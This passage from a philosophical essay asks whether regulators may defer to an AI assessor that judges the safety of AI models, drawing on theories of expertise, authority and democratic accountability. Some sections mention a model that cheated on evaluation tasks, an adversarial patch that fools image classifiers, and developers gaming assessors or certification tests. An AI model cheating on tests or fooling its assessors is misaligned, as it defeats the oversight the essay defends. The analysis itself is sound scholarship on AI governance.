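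Lippert-Rasmussen has his own reason for rejecting step 3. The options open to experts may differ from those open to everyone else, and a mediocre choice from a good set of options can be better than the best choice from a bad set. For example, people who would resist an expert's orders may willingly accept being outvoted. Similarly, a law might allow the AI assessor only to permit or refuse a release, while officials could also negotiate a limited one. If a limited release was often the best option, the assessor could choose correctly between its two options every time and still do worse than officials who sometimes made mistakes. This objection is modest, as Lippert-Rasmussen says himself, and Parliament could answer this version by giving the assessor more options.

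### The right to a competent decision

One defence of epistocracy tries to avoid claiming that experts are entitled to rule. Brennan (2011), in *The Right to a Competent Electorate*, imagines three juries that convict a defendant. One ignored the trial, another relied on bizarre conspiracy theories, and the third convicted the defendant for being a Muslim. Brennan thinks it would be unjust to enforce any of these verdicts, even a correct one. He concludes that citizens have a right not to be deprived of life, liberty or property, or have their prospects significantly altered, by force based on an incompetent or morally unreasonable decision. He calls this the competence principle and applies it to voters as well as juries, so he favours restricting the vote to citizens who are competent enough.

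In a passage quoted in the blog post *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet*, Brennan describes the expert/boss fallacy as treating expertise as a sufficient reason for holding power over others. His own principle disqualifies incompetent people from power but does not give competent people a right to it. He admits that epistocracy still seems to fail the requirement that political arrangements be acceptable to all qualified points of view, but defends it as less unjust than universal suffrage.

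The competence principle gives the regulator a strong reason to use a good AI assessor. Officials who cannot follow the developer's file, and who ignore the only reliable reading of it, are much like the jury that ignored the trial. The principle most clearly protects the developer, since a refusal uses state power against it. But Brennan supports the principle by arguing that it is wrong to expose people to undue risk, and a careless permission would do that to the public.

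The principle is also hard for an AI assessor to satisfy. According to Brennan, a defendant whose jury decided incompetently can object even if the same jury decided all its other cases well. By the same reasoning, a developer could complain if the assessor rejected its model because of the documents' writing style, however accurate the assessor was on other files. A good track record is therefore not enough to meet Brennan's standard. Someone must also be able to find out whether the assessor reached this particular verdict in an acceptable way.

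### Raz and Viehoff on obeying experts

Joseph Raz's theory of authority connects knowledge to a right to decide more directly. According to his normal justification thesis, the usual way to show that one person has authority over another is to show that the other will probably do better at what he already has reason to do by treating her directives as binding than by deciding for himself. In Viehoff's example, you have a heart attack on a plane, and a doctor on board cannot perform the resuscitation but can tell me how to do it. I already have a duty to try to save you, and I will do it better by following the doctor's orders. The AI assessor seems to have authority over the regulator's officials for the same reason, because they already have a duty to keep dangerous models off the market and would do so more reliably by obeying the assessor.

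Viehoff starts from a variant of Raz's theory and argues that it rarely supports political authority. On his account, an expert's authority is compensatory, meaning that obeying her makes up for my own unreliability. Obeying her cannot do this if working out whom to obey and what she requires is as hard for me as the original problem. Viehoff calls this requirement the identifiability condition.

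Some invented figures show how the condition works. Suppose the officials decide correctly 70% of the time on their own, and the best AI assessor is right 90% of the time. If the assessor they might pick by mistake is always wrong, they gain from obeying only if they pick the best one more than 78% of the time (0.7 / 0.9). If the bad assessor is right 40% of the time, they gain as long as they pick the best one more than 60% of the time. Viehoff says that people must be more reliable at identifying the expert than at solving the problem themselves, usually by a wide margin. That is true in the first case but not in the second, where the 60% they need is below their own 70%. How reliably the officials must choose therefore depends on how bad the other assessors on the market are.

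Political authority must also satisfy what Viehoff calls the convergence condition, that most members of a community have reason to obey the same expert. He doubts that expertise can satisfy it. Laws claim to settle what people should do all things considered, so a lawmaker whose authority rested on expertise would need moral expertise. I can judge a shoemaker by whether the shoes fit, even if I can't make shoes myself, but I can judge someone's moral record only by my own moral views. Citizens with different views will therefore identify different people as moral experts, and none of these experts will have authority over the whole community.

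Everyone might converge on an expert without recognizing her as one. Children benefit from obeying their parents even if they don't know that their parents' better judgment is what justifies it. Citizens might similarly obey whoever held a certain title, and they would benefit as long as the title's holders were experts. Viehoff expects such an arrangement to decay. People without expertise would pursue the title for its rewards, and citizens who never knew why it mattered would not notice when its holders were no longer experts.

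Much of this argument depends on the expert's judgments being moral. In a footnote, Viehoff sets aside the case of a government's chief scientist, who may have authority over citizens if they have democratically imposed a duty on themselves to minimize the risk of spreading a disease and can best do so by obeying her. An AI assessor would be in a similar position if Parliament set the highest tolerable probability of serious harm and the assessor only estimated that probability. Citizens with very different moral views could agree on how many planted faults it had found. But if the assessor also decided how much risk was tolerable, citizens who weighed the harms and benefits differently would have reason to prefer assessors with different instructions, and Viehoff's objection would apply in full.

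Certificates for AI assessors could decay as titles do. If officials trusted any certified assessor, developers would have an incentive to build assessors that passed the certification test and did little else. The regulator is better placed than Viehoff's citizens to deal with this problem, because it can revise the test or withdraw the certificate. Viehoff thinks that in politics there is normally nobody above the rulers who can correct a bad practice of obedience.

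Viehoff also distinguishes the claim that people must obey experts because of their expertise from the claim that experts should fill offices that already have authority on other grounds. He denies that experts have a right to such offices but thinks there is some reason to appoint them. Citizens would benefit from a more reliable office-holder even if they could not know she was more reliable. On this view, Parliament could have a reason to pass a statute making an AI assessor the decider, if a machine can hold an office. The duty to respect its rulings would then come from the statute. Parliament's reason for choosing it would be its accuracy, which Viehoff would still have Parliament weigh against the value of making decisions as equals.

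### What changes if the expert is a machine

In *AI rule and a fundamental objection to epistocracy*, Donahue (2025) considers rule by an AI system that is more likely to make correct decisions than any person or group of people. He argues that the most popular objections to epistocracy do not apply to this kind of rule.

Some of the objections lose force when the expert is a machine. A machine belongs to no race or social class, and putting one in charge does not rank any citizen's wisdom above another's. Donahue's definition also rules out Aristotle's point in its original form, because under it no group of people would decide better than the machine. But the definition leaves open whether the machine would decide better together with some people than it would alone, which is probably the more useful comparison for a regulator.

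The worry about hidden bias is harder to dismiss for real systems. Donahue stipulates that his AI ruler is more accurate, but a citizen can reasonably doubt that any actual AI assessor is. Slater notes in *Political Decision-making, Lottocracy, and AI* (2025) that companies have used algorithms to evaluate job applicants' CVs, and that some of these algorithms systematically disadvantaged women. A citizen therefore has some reason to be suspicious of a new system. People build the assessor and write its instructions, so a citizen may also want to know whose views it favours, even if the machine has no class interests of its own.

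On the other hand, an AI assessor is easier to test for bias than an electorate. Officials could give it thousands of pairs of files that differ only in the developer's name and count how often its verdict changed. Nobody could run such a test on all the university graduates in a country. Some biases that Estlund would have to treat as untestable in people can therefore be measured in an AI assessor. No test can rule out a bias that nobody has thought of, but Lippert-Rasmussen would point out that the officials may also have such a bias.

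Donahue's own objection would apply even if everyone agreed that the machine was more accurate. He argues that no form of epistocracy gives a people, as opposed to its individual members, enough opportunity to develop a record of meaningful moral achievement. Suppose one country abolishes child labour after a long public campaign and a vote, and another does so because its AI ruler ordered it. The children are equally well off in both countries, but only the citizens who campaigned and voted have achieved something together.

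Donahue's objection has less force against an AI assessor than against an AI government. Estimating the probability that a model will escape from its sandbox is a technical task, and a people loses no moral achievement by leaving it to a machine. Deciding how much danger to accept, and who should bear it, could more plausibly be a collective moral achievement. A country that handed over this one decision would still make many others for itself. But if it handed over many such decisions, each for equally good reasons, the objection would become more serious.

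### How advice turns into rule

Slater arrives at AI government by extending the philosopher Alexander Guerrero's proposal for legislatures of people chosen by lottery. Guerrero argues that voters cannot follow every complicated issue, which allows wealthy interests to capture the politicians. He would replace elected legislatures with single-issue legislatures of about 300 people each, who would serve for three years and hear advice from experts. He expects these bodies to respond better to public opinion and to govern better. The philosopher Lachlan Umbers doubts this, partly because the wealthy could pay for research by the experts who give the advice.

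Slater grants for the sake of argument that Guerrero's lotteries would provide both responsiveness and good government. But he points out that if these are all that matter, and an AI system would provide more of both, then the AI system should make the laws. He imagines such a system, Landru, named after a computer in *Star Trek*, which tracks the wishes of the whole population and proposes better policies than politicians do.

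In Slater's story, Landru gains authority without anyone seizing power, through steps that each seem sensible at the time. It starts as an adviser, and politicians get into the habit of adopting its proposals. Years later, one politician departs from its guidance and things go badly. Outraged citizens demand automatic deference to Landru, and a referendum approves it.

Slater thinks something has still gone wrong, so authorization must matter as well as responsiveness and good government. If an assistant orders new furniture without being asked, his employer can feel wronged even if she would have ordered the same furniture herself. Likewise, a society governs itself only if it authorizes the important decisions that affect it. One referendum is not enough, because self-government has to continue over time, although Slater does not say how often the public must vote. The public must also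 know something about the reasons for a policy to be responsible for it, so Slater requires AI systems to give explanations that at least some people can understand and pass on to others. He thinks AI could have a legitimate part in making laws if it gave such explanations and the public voted on its proposals.

The demand for authorization is convincing, but the demand for explanations seems too strong for purely factual estimates. People knowingly agree to blood tests whose chemistry they do not understand, because they know roughly how accurate the tests are. They could accept an AI assessor's probability estimate in the same way if its error rates were public. But people cannot learn from error rates what values lie behind a judgment that the risk is acceptable.

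Using an AI assessor only for advice gives it no authority, so the expert/boss fallacy does not arise. Officials still have to identify a good adviser, as Viehoff's argument requires. They also have to give the public a reason for their decision, and "the assessor said so" is an adequate reason for accepting a probability estimate but not for the whole decision.

A legal presumption in favour of the AI assessor's report is harder to justify by the report's accuracy alone. Estlund allows a citizen to resist a claim to authority on the ground that it may involve a bias nobody has identified. The presumption yields only to good evidence, so that objection could never defeat it. Parliament would need some further reason, such as the need for prompt and consistent decisions, to put the burden of proof on objectors.

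All of these objections apply if the AI assessor makes the decision, and they are strongest if it also sets the standard of acceptable risk. The easiest version to defend gives the assessor a role like that of Viehoff's chief scientist. Parliament would set the standard by law and vote regularly on whether to keep the arrangement, and the assessor would only estimate whether a model met the standard.

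An adviser can also become the decider without any change in the law, as Landru did before the referendum. A good test of whether this has happened is whether officials would decide differently if the public's values changed and the report stayed the same. How often they follow the advice is a poor test, since they may be right to accept every estimate. On the figures used earlier, the officials refuse permission even after a favourable report. If the public came to think that releasing a dangerous model was only ten times as bad as holding back a safe one, instead of fifty times, the highest acceptable probability of danger would rise from about 2% to about 9%, and the officials would permit the release on the same report. Officials who were given only the word "acceptable", or who would lose their careers by departing from the report, could not respond to such a change.

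## What keeps expert authority answerable to citizens

Hardly any democratic theorist wants a government without experts. Those who deny that experts have a right to rule must still specify the terms on which officials and citizens may rely on them.

*What is the Problem with Experts?* (Turner, 2001) describes two ways expertise troubles a liberal democracy. Unequal knowledge may turn the rule of citizens into a sham. A liberal state is also supposed to stay neutral while its citizens argue, which is difficult if it pays for experts, depends on them and gives their opinions a special status. Turner's *Public sociology and democratic theory* quotes Friedrich Hayek's point that letting majority opinion guide a government makes sense only if that opinion is independent of the government. A regulator that funded an AI assessor, publicized its reports, and then cited public confidence in them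 as a reason to follow them would be relying on an opinion it had helped to create.

Turner nevertheless thinks that expertise and liberal democracy can coexist in principle. The public decides whether to accept an expert's claim to authority, and it often refuses. The hard cases are experts who never have to persuade the public because their audience is officials. The AI assessor would be in this position, since most citizens would encounter its report only through the regulator's decision. Turner puts the problem more bluntly in later work, which Holst and Molander quote in their writing on the accountability of experts. If a few people have real knowledge that most others cannot understand, then "something has to give," because a democracy is supposed to govern itself by discussion that everyone can follow.

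### Citizens choose aims and experts choose means

In *Rational Deliberation among Experts and Citizens* (2012), Christiano tries to escape this dilemma with a division of labour. Citizens stay "in the driver's seat" by choosing their society's basic aims, while experts and officials work out how to achieve them. Basic aims include everything people value for its own sake, the trade-offs between these values, and any limits on what the state may do to pursue them. Bleeding Heart Libertarians' *values only voting* (2017) summarizes the proposal as voting on values but not on policies, although citizens would still express their values by electing representatives who offer different packages of aims.

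People learn about values and their own interests in ordinary life, but learning economics or toxicology takes full-time study, and most citizens have other jobs. Christiano also thinks that people's backgrounds influence which aims they choose more than which scientific theories they accept, so an equal say matters more in choosing a society's aims than in judging scientific theories.

The arrangement fails if officials and experts pursue their own aims, or if officials ignore the best available science because they cannot follow it. Christiano describes four mechanisms that can prevent this. One, which he calls solidarity, is that people who share aims, such as members of the same party, can trust each other even when they cannot check each other's work. Rival parties have their own experts, who have a strong incentive to point out the other side's mistakes. Experts who make serious errors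 can lose their reputations and their access to politicians, and politicians can lose office.

The remaining mechanism is overlapping understanding. An economist can explain most of a model to a policy analyst, who can explain the main points to a politician or journalist, who can explain some of it to voters. Each step loses detail, and voters may not learn enough to choose between two theories. But each person understands part of the previous person's work, which makes it harder for the economist to get away with nonsense. For an AI assessor, the chain would have to start with researchers who can follow at least part of its analysis. In *Who Checks the Fact-Checkers?*, Williams (2026) gives a reason to keep people in such chains. He argues that treating AI systems as superior carriers of information risks harming the human intermediaries on whom citizens rely, and that it is better to have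 those intermediaries challenge one another.

When these mechanisms work, the expert community filters out theories that no substantial group of experts accepts, and politicians may choose among the rest. Christiano accepts that a politician may have no good reason for preferring one acceptable theory to another. Her decision can still be legitimate because institutions connect it to the best science, even if she could not explain the connection herself.

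In *Democracy, Participation, and Information*, Christiano (2019) came to argue that citizens need to choose the government's aims and also have reasonable confidence that it is pursuing them. Without that confidence, their control is incomplete, and they cannot sensibly revise the aims in light of results. This confidence depends on information, which affluent and educated people tend to have more of, so the division of labour can make political power unequal even when everyone has one vote.

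### How much evidence is enough?

The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists cannot leave values to other people. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so somebody has to decide how much is enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. We want much stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk. Citing the philosopher Heather Douglas, Moore (2020) points out in *Three Models of Democratic Expertise* that laypeople also take on this risk when they defer to an expert, because the expert may be wrong.

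A little algebra shows how an AI assessor could settle a question of values without anyone noticing. Suppose that releasing a dangerous model is k times as bad as holding back a safe one, and that p is the probability that the model is dangerous. Release has the lower expected loss if p × k is less than 1 − p, or in other words if

p < 1 / (1 + k)

An assessor that reports "safe" whenever it puts the probability of danger below 5% is therefore acting as if k were 19, though perhaps nobody chose that value. The regulator's officials, whose k is 50, want a cut-off of about 2%. If the assessor puts the probability that a model is dangerous at 3%, it will report "safe", and the officials will release a model they would have held back if they had seen the probability.

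Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists can avoid such decisions by reporting probabilities and letting others act on them. Having Parliament set the acceptable risk while the AI assessor only estimates it relies on the same idea. Jeffrey's approach solves the problem of the 5% cut-off, but Douglas argued in 2000 that values also enter earlier, while scientists are still producing the data. In her best-known example, research on whether dioxin causes cancer in rats, pathologists had to classify slides of rat liver before anyone could calculate a probability. They looked at the same slides and disagreed about which ones showed tumours. Counting the borderline slides as tumours raises the risk that regulators will restrict a harmless dose, while leaving them out raises the risk that they will permit a harmful one.

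METR faced a similar choice in June 2026, when it estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. METR's figure was 11.3 hours, about 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model had cheated. METR said none of these figures was robust.

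Suppose a law required extra safeguards for any model with a time horizon of more than 40 hours. Parliament would have chosen both the aim and the limit, but whether the law covered GPT-5.6 Sol would depend on how an evaluator scored cheating. The model would be exempt on the lowest of its three time-horizon figures and covered on the other two.

No way of scoring a test attempt in which a model cheats is correct for every purpose. An employer who wants a model to do honest work should count cheating as failure. A regulator worried about models that get around restrictions might be more alarmed by a clever cheat than by an honest success, so scoring it as a failure would hide some of the information the regulator needs. Leaving out the attempts with cheating can mislead if the model cheats mostly on the hardest tasks, because the remaining tasks will be easier than the original set. Evaluators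 know more than members of Parliament about how often this happens, but they have no special knowledge of whether it is worse to burden a harmless model or to exempt a dangerous one.

METR handled this well by publishing the range and saying how unreliable the figures were. Publishing a single number would have hidden the choice. But an evaluation involves hundreds of smaller choices, including what counts as cheating, and Parliament cannot vote on all of them. A workable rule would be to redo the analysis with other defensible choices and refer a choice to accountable officials if changing it could reverse the decision.

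Christiano's view can accommodate inductive risk, because he already counts trade-offs between values as aims, and a trade-off between two kinds of mistake is one of these. But inductive risk makes his boundary harder to enforce, since some of these trade-offs are made in technical work that citizens never see. It also casts doubt on his tolerance of arbitrary choices between respectable theories. If two theories have equal support but one is more likely to let a dangerous model through, an official has a non-scientific reason to choose between them.

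### Putting experts under scrutiny

Citizens cannot object to a hidden choice until someone finds it. Moore therefore thinks that theories of expertise should focus less on Goldman's question of how a novice can identify the real expert, and more on how a society organizes the questioning of experts. In politics, laypeople can usually contribute to expertise rather than only accept or reject it. When experts from Britain's agriculture ministry studied how Chernobyl fallout affected sheep in Cumbria, they failed to recognize that local farmers had relevant knowledge. Better ways of identifying experts might have led people only to the ministry, and not to the farmers.

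Moore describes three ways of organizing scrutiny. Elected representatives can question experts on behalf of citizens. This requires little of citizens but a lot of representatives, which is why Max Weber wanted parliaments to have their own sources of knowledge. Randomly selected citizens can also hear from experts and report to everyone else. In the Citizens' Initiative Review, for example, they examine competing claims and write a balanced summary for the public. Finally, people with a shared interest can recruit or train their own experts, as AIDS activists did when they challenged the design of clinical trials.

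Moore thinks these people need something close to what the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans call interactional expertise, the ability to talk competently about a specialism without being able to practise it. Even this takes effort, and Collins struggled to pass as a gravitational wave physicist in conversation.

The AIDS activists also had leverage, because researchers needed patients for drug trials and the activists could threaten to stop cooperating. People who might be harmed by a new AI model usually have nothing comparable to withhold, so a law would have to give them some other way to hold the regulator and the developer accountable.

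The political theorist Zeynep Pamuk proposes a more formal kind of scrutiny in *Politics and Expertise*. She would revive the science court, in which experts argue opposing sides of a question that matters for policy, and have a jury of citizens judge the case. An adversarial hearing gives each side a motive to look for weaknesses that an agreed report might leave out. If such a court considered GPT-5.6 Sol, one side would presumably argue for the 11.3-hour figure and the other for 270, and the jury would at least learn that the number depended on a choice. But Levy's warning that skilled advocates can out-argue better scientists applies here too.

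Scrutiny has other drawbacks. Moore notes that public challenges can obscure a genuine consensus among experts, which conflicts with Christiano's use of that consensus as a filter. Experts know this, and some respond by hiding their doubts. Economists, for example, have privately admitted reservations about trade policy that they would not mention in public. Closely watched experts may also start doing what looks right to laypeople instead of what they think will work. Moore thinks much depends on having intermediaries who can make good use of what they are shown, and he does not conclude that experts should work in secret.

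### The power to contest and to replace

The philosopher Cristina Lafont, in *Democracy without Shortcuts*, calls deference blind when people have no control over those to whom they defer. By this definition, someone who has to accept whatever an unaccountable panel decides is deferring blindly, however good the panel is. A voter who cannot follow her representative's reasoning about nuclear waste still has some control, and so is not deferring blindly, if she and other voters can hold him to account and remove him.

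Equality by Lot's *Lafont* (2020) describes Lafont's book as a criticism of institutional "shortcuts", including rule by the knowledgeable and rule by people chosen by lottery. Her objection would therefore apply to any citizen jury or AI assessor whose verdict bound everyone who had not taken part. She objects less to a jury that alerts the public to a problem and leaves the decision open.

Elections give citizens only crude control over individual decisions. Philip Pettit argues that citizens need an effective power to contest what the government does, partly because a majority can win every election and still ignore a minority's interests. In his republican theory of freedom, a person is unfree if someone else has unchecked power over her, even if that person treats her well, as a kind master might treat a slave. An AI assessor that nobody could challenge would resemble the kind master,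 however accurate it was.

Contesting a decision effectively takes more than a right to complain. In *Republicanism* (1997), Pettit argues that the government must make its decisions on grounds that people can dispute, and that people must have a channel for their objections and a forum that gives those objections a proper hearing. If the regulator's officials hear an appeal by rerunning the same AI assessor on the same file, the appellant has a channel but hardly a forum, whatever legal procedure the officials follow.

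### Lazar on the duty to explain

Nobody can contest a decision effectively without knowing how it was made. Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, builds a theory of publicity on this point. He asks what power is used for, how it is used, and who uses it. Good aims alone do not make power legitimate. It must also stay within limits, follow known rules, treat like cases alike, and remain open to challenge. The people who use it must have the right to do so, which in government means the community has authorized them democratically.

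Lazar argues that power cannot meet these standards in secret. If a town used a computer to choose 100 litter constables at random, notified them privately, and kept no record, you could not tell a real constable from an impostor. Lazar therefore thinks the town would have failed to give a constable the authority to order you to pick up litter that you did not drop. In the regulator's case, citizens would need to be able to find out that Parliament had approved the use of an AI assessor, and that the regulator was using the approved version.

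On Lazar's account, officials owe explanations mainly to the political community as a whole, not only to the person a decision affects. They must be able to supply an explanation from which a "reasonably competent" citizen could tell whether they were using their power legitimately, but they do not have to explain every decision to every citizen. They must identify the rules and evidence behind a decision, the people responsible for it, and the value judgments built into the system, though they need not account for everything that happens inside a neural network. They should also be able to say whether small changes in the input would have reversed the result.

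Australia's Robodebt scheme shows why people need to know which rules an automated system applies. The system sent thousands of people notices demanding repayment of welfare benefits, and a court case revealed that it had relied on averaging their incomes, a method that had no legal basis. Knowing that rule was enough to see what was wrong, without studying the software in detail.

Pettit's ideal of freedom requires removing every possibility of wrongful interference. Lazar thinks this is neither achievable nor desirable, and he would settle for reducing the risk. But both agree that people must be able to challenge those who hold power over them.

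### Must citizens understand the reasons?

The theorists disagree about how much citizens have to understand. Christiano asks for little understanding of the science, provided that institutions keep policy informed by it and citizens can be reasonably confident that their aims are being pursued. Hardoš (2014), in *'Expert Review'*, compares the role of experts with that of judges who review legislation. He argues that democratic oversight must cover experts' reliability and transparency, even if it does not cover the substance of what they contribute. Pettit and Lafont put control first, but Lafont also wants citizens to be able to endorse the laws they live under, which requires some grasp of the reasons for them. Moore thinks that somebody outside the expert group must engage with the substance, though representatives or activists can do this for everyone else.

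Lazar asks for more, because he thinks a community that relies on opaque systems to make its decisions is less self-governing. He compares it to a person who bases every decision on horoscopes and, by luck, does very well. This person seems less self-determining than someone who makes the same choices and understands why they are right.

The astrology example is persuasive partly because horoscopes don't work. The believer doesn't understand his choices, but he also has no good reason to trust the astrologer. People who agree to blood tests they don't understand have good reason to trust the results if they know how accurate the tests are. Lazar accepts that opacity can be tolerable in medicine, because researchers can measure whether treatments work, patients have good reason to trust their doctors, and doctors and patients want the same thing. He doubts that these conditions usually hold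 when governments use computational systems.

Tests on planted faults can partly measure how often an AI assessor errs, but the developer who submits a file for assessment wants a particular answer. Citizens may be able to rely on published error rates for the estimate of risk if someone independent can examine the evidence in a disputed case. They still need to understand the rules, the value choices and how to challenge a verdict.

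### Six conditions for relying on an AI assessor

The theories together support six conditions, each with a test that someone could apply to a real AI assessor.

| Condition | Test | Main support |
|---|---|---|
| Track record | Do people outside the developer know how often the assessor is wrong about dangerous models and about safe ones? | Goldman; Hardoš |
| Independence | Is the assessor free of the developer's control, and does it catch errors that the assessed system and other assessors miss? | Goldman; Christiano, on competition |
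| Publicity | Could a reasonably competent citizen find out what rules, evidence and methods lie behind a verdict, and who authorized their use? | Lazar |
| Contestability | Can people affected by a verdict have it reconsidered by someone who is able to change it? | Pettit; Moore; Pamuk |
| Accountable value choices | Did people who answer to the public make every value choice that could reverse the decision? | Christiano, as amended by the argument from inductive risk |
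| Power to replace | Could the public, through its representatives, stop using the assessor and still get the decisions made? | Lafont; Lazar |

The last test is whether the decisions would still get made if the assessor were dismissed. A legal power to dismiss an assessor is of little use if nobody else can do the work. Officials who had relied on one assessor for ten years might have no staff left who could read a transcript.

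How strictly each condition applies depends on the assessor's role. An adviser mainly needs a good track record and enough independence to be worth hearing. An assessor whose verdict creates a presumption must also be contestable in practice. An assessor that makes the final decision must meet all six conditions in full, because no official can catch its mistakes before they affect the public.

Some of the conditions also conflict. Publishing every test case would make a track record easier to check, but developers could then train their assessors to pass those cases. A regulator could instead publish the methods and error rates, and let only outside researchers inspect the current cases, in confidence.

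The power to replace an expert can also threaten the expert's independence. Moore describes experts in government as having divided loyalties, because they answer both to their peers and to the politicians who employ them. He mentions a criminal justice expert who resigned from Britain's Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs over what the expert saw as political vetting of new members. Officials who wanted to approve a popular model could similarly keep replacing AI assessors until one approved it. To prevent this, the law could set in advance the error rate that would justify replacing an assessor, and have a body with no say over releases measure it.

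## Whether an AI system can take the expert's place in these theories

Officials could run all six tests on an AI assessor, but an assessor that passed might still not warrant deference, because the theorists behind the conditions were mostly thinking about people. Hardwig, for example, lets a layperson reject an expert who is lying or covering for colleagues, and it is unclear whether an AI system can do either.

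### Trust and mere reliance

Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, starts from what she calls the necessary trust view, which she finds widely accepted among philosophers who study how scientists share knowledge. On this view, scientists depend on colleagues whose work they cannot check, so modern research would be impossible if they did not trust each other. Trust here means more than reliance. In the philosopher Annette Baier's account, a colleague we trust can betray us, for example by inventing data, while a freezer we merely rely on can only disappoint us by breaking. People can therefore trust only those whom they can hold responsible.

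This trust has safeguards, such as training, peer review and written records that colleagues can inspect. But the safeguards also depend on trust, because somebody has to believe that the reviewers were honest and the records truthful. The philosopher Torsten Wilholt adds that researchers must trust each other's value choices. The pathologists who classified borderline slides of rat liver made such choices, and everyone who used their counts trusted them to choose acceptably.

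Instruments fit into this picture because people are responsible for them. When we cross a bridge, we trust its engineers and builders. A biologist who doesn't know how her microscope works trusts the people who do. Koskinen argues that AI breaks this arrangement because many AI systems are what the philosopher Paul Humphreys calls essentially opaque. A process is essentially opaque to someone if, given the kind of being she is, she could never know everything about it that bears on whether to believe its results. The biologist could take a course on optics, but no course would make many AI systems transparent, even to their developers. As a result, nobody can take full, informed responsibility for the value choices that affect the results.

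One of her examples is an attack on image classifiers by Tom Brown and colleagues. They designed a small, colourful patch. When it appeared in a photograph, the classifiers reported a toaster, whatever else the photograph showed. It is not entirely clear why the patch works.

The philosophers Juan Durán and Nico Formanek answer the general problem by arguing that scientists may rely on an opaque simulation if it consistently gives reliable results, as shown by validation tests, its history of successes and failures, and expert knowledge. Scientists can examine the testing even when they can't see how the simulation works. Koskinen agrees that this describes current practice well, but she objects that it justifies only reliance and does not address responsibility.

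She is right that the two views conflict, but this does not show that reliance is irrational. Officials can still hold the people who tested the AI assessor responsible for counting its errors honestly. But a tester vouches for less than the microscope's designer does, because the tester can say how often the assessor has been right but not how it reaches its verdicts.

That is enough for some purposes, but it has two weaknesses. First, a classifier with an excellent record on ordinary photographs could still misclassify one that contains the patch, and a developer who wants a favourable verdict has a motive to look for a similar trick. Testers would have to search for such tricks as well as count errors on files without them. Second, an assessor's judgments may reflect value choices that testers miss. If testers discover that it usually treats borderline cheating as harmless, for example,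 an official can take responsibility for using it anyway, but she cannot answer for a tendency that nobody has discovered.

Koskinen also considers whether the official and the assessor could count as a single agent, with the official taking responsibility for both. The philosophers Orestis Palermos and Duncan Pritchard allow a person and an instrument to form one extended agent, but only if the person can monitor how the instrument is working, which the assessor's opacity prevents. Andy Clark drops that requirement, but then the official would be taking responsibility for a part of "herself" that she cannot inspect, and the public would learn very little from her signature.

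Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) use a less demanding idea of trust in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*. Writing from Google, which develops such systems, they base trust in AI on competence that people can verify, on whether others can show the AI's claims to be false, and on conduct that respects good standards of inquiry. In Koskinen's terms, this is reliance rather than trust. The disagreement is partly about the meaning of "trust", but an assessor that met all these standards still could not answer for a mistake, so somebody else would have to.

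### Instrument or expert?

The language people use about AI can hide this need for somebody to answer for a decision. In *Experts in paper, carbon and silicon*, Boisseau objects to the "unscrupulous" presentation of AI systems as making decisions or issuing diagnoses. A thermometer does not diagnose a fever. If a regulator announces that its AI assessor "decided" to clear a model, it obscures the fact that an official decided to accept the assessor's report.

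Boisseau (2026) rejects the analogy between AI and human experts. In *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, Majszak and Sartori (2026) reply that the analogy's defenders need to show only that AI can be a source of epistemic authority and trust, not that it is an expert. They also think AI is a new kind of case, in which something can be both a scientific instrument and an expert.

Ferrario, Termine and Facchini (2024) take a stricter view of expertise. In *Experts or Authorities?*, they argue that genuine expertise requires understanding, so AI systems cannot have it however accurate their predictions are. They allow such systems at most a weak authority in certain contexts, according to a summary in the Institute of Biomedical Ethics and History of Medicine's *New Publication*. Grundmann, however, treats Ramanujan as an expert without understanding, which suggests that expertise does not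 require it.

The regulator does not have to decide whether an AI assessor counts as an expert. It can have the assessor calibrated like an instrument and also question it like an expert witness, so Majszak and Sartori's position is plausible as an account of when to believe an assessor. It does not answer Koskinen's argument, because an AI assessor cannot take the blame for its errors, however accurate or fluent it is.

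### Replacing one's reasons or adding to them

*Expert Authority and Its Assessment* points out that people can also rely on experts without believing them on their authority. So even if officials may rely on an AI assessor, that doesn't settle how much weight they should give its report.

For human authorities, Zagzebski extended Raz's idea of pre-emptive reasons from action to belief. On her view, people should replace their existing evidence with the authority's testimony (*Making sense of epistemic authority*, 2025). The main argument for this view, as Lange explains in *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025), appeals to track records. If an authority is reliably better than you are, any compromise between her judgment and yours will tend to be less accurate than her judgment alone.

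Suppose that officials judge 70% of models correctly, that the AI assessor judges 90% correctly, and that their errors are independent. The officials and the assessor will disagree on 34% of the models. Officials who always side with the assessor will be right 90% of the time, but if they follow their own opinion in a quarter of the disagreements, their accuracy drops to 85%.

Lange thinks this argument is especially tempting for AI systems, which do not get tired and may be extremely accurate in a narrow field. But he thinks AI also makes the standard objections to preemption more serious. An authority may have overlooked something that a layperson knows, and users may assume that a very accurate machine has already taken their information into account. Preemption can also trap people in a community that trusts the wrong authorities, and a machine shows no hesitation or self-doubt that might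 alert them. Finally, a doctor who gives up her own reasoning for an unexplained diagnosis is left with no reasons.

The first two objections rest partly on predictions about how people will behave, and experiments could test those predictions. The last objection applies more to an image classifier than to a language model that explains its verdict at length, although the explanation may not describe what produced the verdict.

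Lange's alternative is a total evidence view, in which the AI system's output is one reason among others. On this view, users should defer by default, but withhold or reconsider their deference if the question falls outside the field in which the system was validated, if there is evidence of bias or repeated errors, if a comparably reliable person or AI system disagrees, or if they have independent evidence that the system plausibly did not consider.

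This is closer to preemption than it first appears, because the user still defers in ordinary cases. Zagzebski's defenders could also accept evidence of bias, or a question outside the system's field, as a reason to doubt that the system is an authority on the matter. The two sides mainly disagree about what to do with independent evidence when the system is still a good authority.

The track-record argument is incomplete here because it is based only on whether verdicts are right or wrong. The regulator also needs to know the probability of danger. On the earlier figures, that probability is 2.7% after a favourable report, just above the officials' limit of about 2%. The table shows what happens if the officials add their own opinion, with errors independent of the assessor's.

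| Officials' own opinion | Odds of safety after a favourable report | Probability of danger | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No better than a coin toss | 36 to 1 | 2.7% | Refuse |
| Right 70% of the time, and favourable | 84 to 1 | 1.2% | Release |
| Right 70% of the time, and unfavourable | About 15 to 1 | 6.1% | Refuse |

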